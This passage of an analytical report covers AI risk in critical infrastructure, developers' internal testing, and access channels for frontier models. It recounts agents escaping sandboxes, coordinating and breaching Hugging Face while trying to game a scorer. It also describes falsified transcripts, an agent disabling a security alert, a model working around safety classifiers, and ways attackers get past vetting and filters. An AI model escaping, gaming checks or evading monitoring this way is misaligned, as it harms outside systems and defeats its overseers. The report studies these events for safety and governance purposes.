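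In the agencies' example, a fictional operator uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The system can only read plant data and recommend work. If it makes the error described in the example, the operator replaces a part too early. The example illustrates the approach well because the operator gets most of the benefit while keeping $h$ small. This would be harder with a system whose value comes from reacting within seconds.

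Operators should also demand that vendors disclose the AI in their products, where its models run and how to switch it off, though Stewart and colleagues' account of bargaining power suggests that a small waterworks may not get an answer.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published stricter guidance on agents in May 2026. They address it to government and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary businesses, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Few control-room jobs would count as low-risk and non-sensitive. In another of their scenarios, an organisation gives an agent wide permission to write files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow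 it. The agencies also describe how an attacker can keep using an approval that should have lapsed if a system checks permissions only when it starts.

Later work has added less about language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency advised owners of OT used in defence and national security to assume that attackers may already be inside their networks and to keep verifying every user and device. It also warned that adding AI to OT creates new openings for disruption. NIST's planned guide to AI in critical infrastructure was still a concept note in April 2026. Sheh and Stanley's plan for it covers the sector's need for predictable behaviour and systems that fail safely.

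All of this guidance is voluntary. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that an industry coalition asked CISA in October for binding security standards, but only for operational technology (OT) that federal agencies own. The standards would not cover most power and water companies.

### Whether interlocks and human review are enough

A plant engineer may object that the $100 million figure for direct control is unrealistic, because no sensible plant relies on one controller. Plants have interlocks, which block an unsafe action whoever orders it, for example by shutting a valve when the pressure passes a limit. This is a strong objection, because an interlock protects a chemical plant as the bank's daily limit protected the medical practice.

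In a worked example from ABB, the yearly likelihood of losing cooling water, which could rupture a distillation column, is one in ten. Ordinary protections, such as good design, restricted access and pressure relief, reduce the yearly likelihood of the accident to one in ten million. Adding a safety function that fails once in 100 demands reduces it to one in a billion.

Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the protections fail independently, which may not be true if an AI system runs them. Suppose two protections each fail one time in ten, so that both fail one time in 100. If the operator lets the same model run both, and any misreading that defeats one also defeats the other, both fail one time in ten and the accident becomes ten times more likely. The Edinburgh lecture lists such shared causes among the things engineers should consider when they set a level. Using the same model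 in several plants could also cause correlated failures across them.

A controller that makes more mistakes triggers the emergency shutdown more often. If a plant needs its shutdown once in ten years, and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident will occur on average once every 10,000 years. If a new AI controller makes ten errors a year that each require a shutdown, the average becomes once every 100 years, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. The engineers who approved the shutdown assumed a controller that made far fewer such errors.

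Interlocks protect only against dangers their designers foresaw. A grid controller could cut power to the wrong district, including a hospital, without exceeding any limit on its equipment. Some operators also have far weaker protection. Greig reports recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated equipment.

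Human review may weaken as the model improves. The hypothetical adviser gives 10,000 recommendations a year, and ten of them are wrong. If five operators share the work, each sees about 2,000 recommendations a year, two of them wrong. An operator who has agreed with the system a thousand times in a row has little reason to expect the next recommendation to be wrong.

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Average yearly loss |
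|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | $20 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | $5 million |

The last row shows that halving the error rate gains nothing if reviewers also start to miss one error in ten instead of one in 20. The OT guidance warns that staff who rely too much on AI may overlook safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. False alarms can make this worse by distracting operators. The guidance gives no estimate of how far or how fast review declines, so the 80% and 90% figures are only illustrations. In the Claude Code data described earlier, experienced users approved fewer actions individually, though software is a much more forgiving setting.

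An operator can measure the decline in its own control room by inserting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its staff catch, as airports do when they add images of weapons to baggage scans. The test would have to run in a simulator or block the planted errors before they reached the equipment, and it would take staff time. Without some such measurement, the most important number, the 95% in the first table, is a guess.

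Attentive operators cannot prevent harm if an AI system acts too fast for them to intervene. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop similarly warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Protection for such systems has to come from interlocks and limits on what the systems can reach.

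### What it costs to do without AI

Refusing AI may also cause accidents. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, expects AI to improve demand forecasts, reduce manual errors and speed up decisions when the grid is under stress (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). The American Public Power Association quotes a white paper that attributes many operators' interest in AI to the increasing attention, knowledge and abstract reasoning that control-room work demands. Stewart and colleagues write that data centres make demand harder to predict because their consumption follows computing work instead of the weather or the time of day. These sources describe a real problem, but the benefits ERCOT lists are expectations, not measurements.

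The formula can include the cost of refusing the adviser. Suppose that unaided operators make two uncaught errors a year at $10 million each. They lose $20 million a year, compared with $5 million with the adviser, so refusing it costs $15 million a year. If operators get used to the adviser and catch only 80% of its errors, the loss with the adviser also reaches $20 million and its advantage disappears.

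Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the measure of acceptable risk. They argue that AI failures differ distinctly and unpredictably from human ones, and that safety limits concern harm, regardless of the system's intended task. Their paper is mainly about military systems, but the argument also applies to a power station. Their case against basing the limit on human performance is persuasive. If the tolerable rate is one overflow in 50,000 years, a controller that allows one in 1,000 years is unacceptable, even if human operators would allow one in 500.

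Where a control room already depends on human judgement, the alternative to an AI adviser is a person working without one. An infrastructure operator that ignores this comparison may choose the more dangerous option. The comparison also needs to allow for correlated failure, since one faulty model could mislead many control rooms at the same time.

What an operator loses by refusing AI also depends on which AI it refuses. Predictive models can forecast demand and schedule power plants, and operators have years of experience with them. If a utility uses those models and gives its engineers a language model for searching manuals, but keeps the language model away from the switches, it loses only the benefit a language model could add by controlling equipment directly. Nobody has yet shown how large that benefit is.

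## Internal use and test environments as deployments

Before a power company can connect a language model to its switches, the developer will have trained and tested the model and probably let its own staff use it. That staff use is already a deployment, including under the definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers applying a system to certain real-world tasks. Testing fits that definition less clearly, but an agent that escapes from a test can harm outsiders in the same way.

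### What a model can reach before release

A model used inside the company that developed it may have more access than any customer would give it. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model OpenAI's staff use before release can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. A mistake with that access can affect the systems OpenAI uses to develop and run its products.

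Developers can also run very large numbers of copies of a model internally. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. During training, models take many actions that nobody reviews individually, and they have not yet finished the safety training that comes before release.

Developers also have reason to remove filters to elicit a model's capabilities, as OpenAI does when it tests for cyberattack skills. The developer therefore has to run the model in one of its most dangerous configurations to find out which safeguards the model needs.

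Some models never undergo a release check. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on the similarly sized research prototype. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But they all shared one internal service for installing software. They used it to leave one another messages, and previously unknown flaws in it gave some of them a route to the internet.

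About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on OpenAI customers' data.

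OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training obtained internet access they were not supposed to have | An internal team noticed at about this time, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the shared service to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
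| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed the service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI had not noticed |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face |

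Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. The June decision seems the most serious error, because responders had already identified both the test and the message board. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

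METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had been given tasks with no solution by mistake. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way, so they looked there for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it agrees that many already had the answer and continued because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not actually check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

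The finding on motive is less certain than the number of agents. METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

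### What came from the setting and what came from the model

METR later proposed questions for investigators of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that some concern the conditions and the active safeguards, and others concern whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's findings on the July incident partly answer both kinds.

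| Part of the incident | What the setting contributed | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a way to cheat | Tasks that had no solution | Persistence, and a tendency to cheat that training had reinforced |
| Getting out | A shared service with a connection to the internet | The skill to find and combine unknown flaws |
| Working together | A place where agents could leave messages | A readiness to collaborate, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training on teamwork |

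The agents also ran without the protections in OpenAI's products or the monitoring the company used for much of its internal coding and training. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, so weaknesses in the company's security may predate the models.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is strong evidence that the setting mattered, although the figure is OpenAI's own and the word "could" suggests it is a best case.

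Even a hundredfold drop in the rate at which agents attack outside systems may not be enough when a test involves tens of thousands of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 agents take a test and 4% of them, or 1,200, would attack outside systems under laboratory conditions. Cutting that rate a hundredfold still leaves 12, and a single agent that gets out can tell the others how it did so.

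The model mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took the same tests under the same reduced safeguards, but the research prototype drove the main attack and the Sol agents played a smaller part. This was not a controlled comparison, since the number of agents on each model may have differed. Agents on the same model also behaved differently from one another. Some read the messages and declined to take part, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical".

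A less skilled model would probably not have escaped the same sandbox, because getting out required finding unreported flaws. The prototype might have been just as persistent in a sandbox with no shared service, but it would have lacked this way out. A capability score would have measured the prototype's skill, and a review of the network might have found the escape route, but neither alone would have predicted the break-in.

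The effects of the setting and the model are also harder to separate than the table suggests. OpenAI trained the prototype while agents had access to the earlier message board and to the internet through the same service. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. A weakness in one environment may therefore have produced a tendency in the model that would persist in a better environment.

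OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have caught the attack. When it replayed the recorded activity, it got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they should do better on this incident than on one of a different kind.

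### Other incidents in testing and training

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed breaches of real systems during tests, and in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described 122 test runs with live internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. It also reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". His claim is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

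OpenAI has disclosed that a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics site and obtained data. On 20 September, an agent in another training run used a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

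Detection was much faster than in July, when it took eight days from the start of the breach. The decision to stop was slower than one might expect. OpenAI had said in August that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company may not have classed the September alert as one of the most severe.

OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people may still take hours to give the order. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitoring system can also trigger the stop, which would remove that delay when the system detects the problem.

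### Different protections at each stage

In November 2026 OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves from research to public use. It relies on four layers: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. The layers it relies on most differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
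| Research | Isolated environments with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, outside the isolation | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for individuals and organisations | Alignment, blocking safeguards and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily the company can monitor it. Staff then use the model with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public version. This closes one gap that became apparent in July, but only for internal use. Tests of a model's maximum ability still have to run without the filters, so they rely on isolation and monitoring instead.

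The step from research to internal use is the hardest to justify. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, and it calls the move to internal use a major change in risk. Yet that move removes the model's isolation and makes safety depend more on alignment. The safety review between the stages therefore needs strong evidence that the model will behave well.

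OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, shows that that evidence is still incomplete. The company treats its tests as proxies for real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is reassuring, but it means that failure rates from tests do not carry over directly to real use. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

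An ordinary misunderstanding by an agent can also have more serious consequences inside an AI developer than it probably would in most offices. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* gives an example from the same post, in which a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notices and disabled a security alert.

### Safety cases for training, and the frameworks

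After July, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. For models like Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. These requirements depend on a model's capability and its use of tools, so they apply to a research prototype whether or not anyone plans to release it.

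In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI goes further and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI hopes the documents will amount to safety cases, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

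Making a safety case is even harder for a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case covers a system in a given context, but a model in training changes every day, so an argument written at the start will soon describe an outdated version of the model. The developer would have to specify which changes in the model's behaviour invalidate the argument and stop the run when they appear. The Insider reports that OpenAI already requires an approved safety justification for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

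The main frameworks treat these stages less thoroughly. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, whether or not they are meant for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) mainly covers released models and includes internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. In September 2025, Google extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. That provision depends on both capability and scale, so a small test of a capable model might fall outside it.

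Outsiders have so far had little chance to check what happens before release. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first work concerns models in training and internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

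## One model, several access channels: consumer, enterprise, government and research

OpenAI lets Apollo and METR see things that its customers cannot, because of who the two organizations are and what they plan to do. After release, developers sort their ordinary users into access channels in much the same way. An access channel is a route by which a class of users reaches a model, with its own terms and safeguards. Several channels can lead to the same weights, so a capability test gives one result for all of them, although the risk may be much higher in some than in others.

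### What a developer can change without retraining

A developer that hosts its own model can decide separately for each channel who gets access, which filters run, what it logs, which tools it offers and which uses the contract allows. Most filters are programs separate from the model that check requests and answers, so the developer can switch them on for one account and off for another.

The instructions that come with a channel also affect how a model behaves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the company's consumer app improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A firm that builds on the API writes its own instructions, so its product may handle the same requests less well.

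A developer can also offer a powerful model through a narrow tool. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two models. But all Claude Enterprise customers have access to Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. These customers get much of the defensive benefit without being able to send the model whatever requests they like.

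The table shows typical arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026.

| | Consumer | Enterprise | Government | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Nearly anyone, with identity checks for some | Organisations with a contract | Agencies that apply separately or negotiate | Verified heads of university and nonprofit laboratories |
| Filters | Full public set | Full public set, or fewer after approval | Fewer for some security work | Full public set, or fewer for vetted life scientists |
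| Logs | Developer keeps conversations | Kept for 30 days, held by the customer, or none | Depends on the agreement | Usually as on a business plan |
| Tools | The developer's own apps | The customer's own systems, and products such as Claude Security | Tools inside the agency's network | Business tools, and laboratory equipment for a few |
| Permitted uses | Standard usage policy | Standard policy plus contract terms | Negotiated, and sometimes disputed | Standard policy, plus professional research for vetted users |

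A person's channel depends on the account she uses. A doctor might have a personal account, a hospital account and access through a university laboratory's plan. If a request is refused on the hospital account, or that account logs more than she wants, she can try the others.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They have identical weights, and Fable 5.1 is the version for the general public. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That judgement applies to both versions because it concerns the weights, but what a user can get out of the model depends on the version.

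Fable 5.1 checks for harmful cyber requests in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything related to cyberattacks to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The system card and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describe how the versions treat some common requests.

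| Request | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for users vetted in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in a program's source code | Answers | Answers |
| Find flaws in a compiled program | Hands over to an Opus model | Answers |
| Write an exploit, which is code that attacks through a flaw | Hands over to an Opus model | Answers |
| Explain school biology or a medical test | Answers, with occasional false alarms | Answers |
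| Help develop a drug | Hands over to an Opus model | Answers |

For example, some people have good reasons to search compiled programs for flaws, but attackers do it more often, so Anthropic blocks these requests.

With the safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did not report separate cyber results for Fable 5.1, because its filters intervened in every cyber evaluation and left its performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Testing the model without safeguards therefore greatly overstates what the public can do with it, as long as the filters hold. Anthropic found no critical way around them, but describes breaking them as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

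The filters also reduce performance for honest users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap probably comes mostly from tasks that the filters redirected to the weaker model.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards and the other safeguards in place. The Cyber Verification Program already gave security workers reduced safeguards on older models, and when Mythos 5.1 launched, Anthropic planned to add it soon. Access to Mythos 5.1 began with a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend it to more domestic and foreign partners. The announcement gives few details about how Anthropic checks applicants.

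Anthropic first offered the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, in June to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme it ran with the US government.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak tiers

OpenAI sells Astra to the public with its standard safeguards and offers reduced safeguards for security work through its Daybreak programme. The programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, which used automated checks to verify individuals' identities. By April, the company was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

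| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions |
| Typical work | Reviewing and repairing one's own code | Analysing malware and responding to attacks | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits |
| Astra's cyber safeguards | Standard | Standard in most cases | Fewer refusals |
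| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key, and turns off passwords and ordinary email recovery for the account. Completing every step does not guarantee approval.

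Organisations apply by answering questions about their security work, their planned tasks and the accounts they will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and says that no purchase or contract guarantees approval. Governments apply through a separate form. After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular staff or projects, and on newer models the user has to switch it on for each piece of work. This applies the minimum-access rule to a model's refusals, since a security engineer drafting a memo does not need a model that will write exploits.

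To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also have a dedicated project with an approved list of network addresses, so a stolen key should not work from a thief's own computer.

GPT-5.6 Cyber differs from the Anthropic pair in its training. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that it is built on GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for security work. It may have abilities that Sol lacks, so a test of Sol cannot stand in for a test of it. Astra with fewer refusals is simpler to assess, because OpenAI had already tested that model for its Critical rating with refusals almost entirely removed.

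A channel's terms can also change much faster than a model. On 21 November OpenAI's help page said that only Daybreak Red customers could get fewer refusals from Astra. By 30 November, Blue users could get them too if they worked in an organisation approved for Red. A safety review of Astra's channels written on 21 November would have been out of date nine days later, without any new model.

### Government as user and gatekeeper

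Governments also decide who else may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic staff. It came after researchers at Amazon used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other capable models could have provided the same information.

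Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Access began to return after the government told Anthropic on 26 June that it could redeploy Mythos. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Many existing identity checks would not help, since a driving licence can confirm a name and age without showing citizenship.

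Governments may need a version of a model that the public does not get. Filters built for the public would block many legitimate requests from intelligence analysts. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said the models refused less often when handling classified material.

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over which uses such a contract should allow. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon answered that the law already limited its conduct, that it had no plans for such uses, and that a private supplier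 should not be able to veto military operations.

At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defence work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were provisional and did not settle who should set the limits.

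Anthropic and the US government continued to cooperate in some areas. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists the government among those with access to Mythos 5 in June, and by September Anthropic was running its life sciences programme in partnership with the government. This does not show that they had agreed on surveillance or weapons.

Capability thresholds don't help with this dispute, because sorting millions of intercepted messages by political content takes only ordinary reading ability. So the limits have to come from law or contract. A contract is hard to enforce if the model runs on a classified network, where the developer may not be able to see how anyone uses it. Anthropic's point about reliability is the strongest part of its case, because a developer usually knows more than its customer about how often a model fails. The Pentagon has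 a fair argument that courts and elected officials should set the limits on surveillance, but that argument is weaker if the law is years behind the technology.

### How users get around the channel

Vetting reduces the number of dangerous users in a channel but makes each account more valuable to an attacker. The following comparison illustrates this with invented figures for one year.

| | Public channel | Vetted channel |
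|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Users who try to carry out an attack | 100 | 0.1 |
| Stolen accounts used for an attack | None | 0.1 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 50% |
| Expected successful attacks | 1 | 0.1 |

Attackers don't need to steal public accounts because they can easily open their own. They have more reason than most people to apply for the vetted channel, so the table assumes that one in 100,000 approved users is an attacker, compared with one in a million members of the public. The vetted channel still causes only a tenth as many attacks in total. But the average vetted account is 1,000 times as dangerous as the average public one, and if the programme grew to 100,000 users with the same checks, it would add as much risk as the whole public channel. OpenAI planned in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, so how well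 the checks work at scale matters a good deal.

Anthropic says companies that copy its models' abilities, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts. In response, it stopped new API accounts from editing a model's earlier context while keeping its reasoning, a known way to extract that reasoning. The restriction applies to all new accounts, so no one has to decide which are fake.

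Anthropic also checks some users' identities. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic may ask for a government-issued document when a user tries to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Persona, which also verifies ages for OpenAI, runs the process. A document check does little to stop an attacker who borrows or buys a real person's identity, and it reveals nothing about what a verified user will do later.

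The model cannot reliably tell who is using it. Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Anyone who gets into a less restricted channel may therefore be able to get its help attacking a system just by claiming to have permission.

Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring for unusual behaviour. OpenAI's security keys address the same problem. In the comparison above, preventing all theft would halve the vetted channel's risk, about as much as perfect vetting would.

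**Resale.** An approved company could pass its access on to others, deliberately or by building it into a product. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell, proxy or embed their access, or to use it for customer-facing work. It tells companies that serve customers through the same account to confine Daybreak to internal projects. The medical software firm from earlier sections could use Daybreak to test its own code, but not to answer its customers' questions. OpenAI can enforce these rules only if it can detect violations, which requires some record of use.

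Many regulated businesses want contracts with zero data retention, under which the developer checks each prompt and response and then discards them. Some attacks are only visible across many requests, so a developer that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times, looking for a version that gets past the safeguards. A state's spies may also divide their work among several accounts.

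In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who previously had zero retention. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can look at flagged material, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult, and both companies then looked for a compromise. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), data stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Anthropic's system, announced on 1 September, also lets customers hold the data, but its flags go directly to the customer, whose staff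 review them (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

The Anthropic arrangement works well when an outsider has stolen an employee's credentials, because the customer wants to find the thief. It works less well if the customer, or the person reading its alerts, is misusing the model. Smaller firms may also lack the people to review alerts, since, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer has to staff the alert queue. OpenAI's version gives the developer more chance to act, but a narrow signal may not be enough to tell a security test from a real attack.

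Anthropic planned to phase in its system from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. For those customers it accepted, at least for a while, the gap that its June rule was meant to close. OpenAI, by contrast, reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, with written notice.

Vetting establishes who a user is and what they say they will do, but it cannot rule out that an approved security tester will later attack a former employer. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but the model usually cannot verify who owns a system, just as it cannot verify whether a possible phishing email comes from a real colleague.

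A vetted user can also cause harm without meaning to. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations with cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. So an honest tester could ask for an attack on one machine and find that the agent has also attacked others. The breaches of real systems during developers' own tests suggest this is a practical concern. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but that could still mean nearly 100 in every million.

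Vetting users does not prevent this kind of failure, which calls for limits on what the agent can reach, such as running it on a test network with no route to anyone else's computers. A developer that removes filters for trusted users has more reason to insist on such limits, because those filters might have stopped the agent.

### Objections to sorting users

The most common complaint about filters is that they mostly inconvenience honest people, which is almost certainly true. Suppose filters intervene in 1% of sessions and one session in 100,000 is an attack. Even if the filters catch every attack, 999 of every 1,000 interventions affect someone honest. The SANS writers who were blocked while using Fable were presumably among them. Anthropic has since reduced the burden. It says Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool than Fable 5's, and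 its biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless basic questions than they did when Fable 5 launched.

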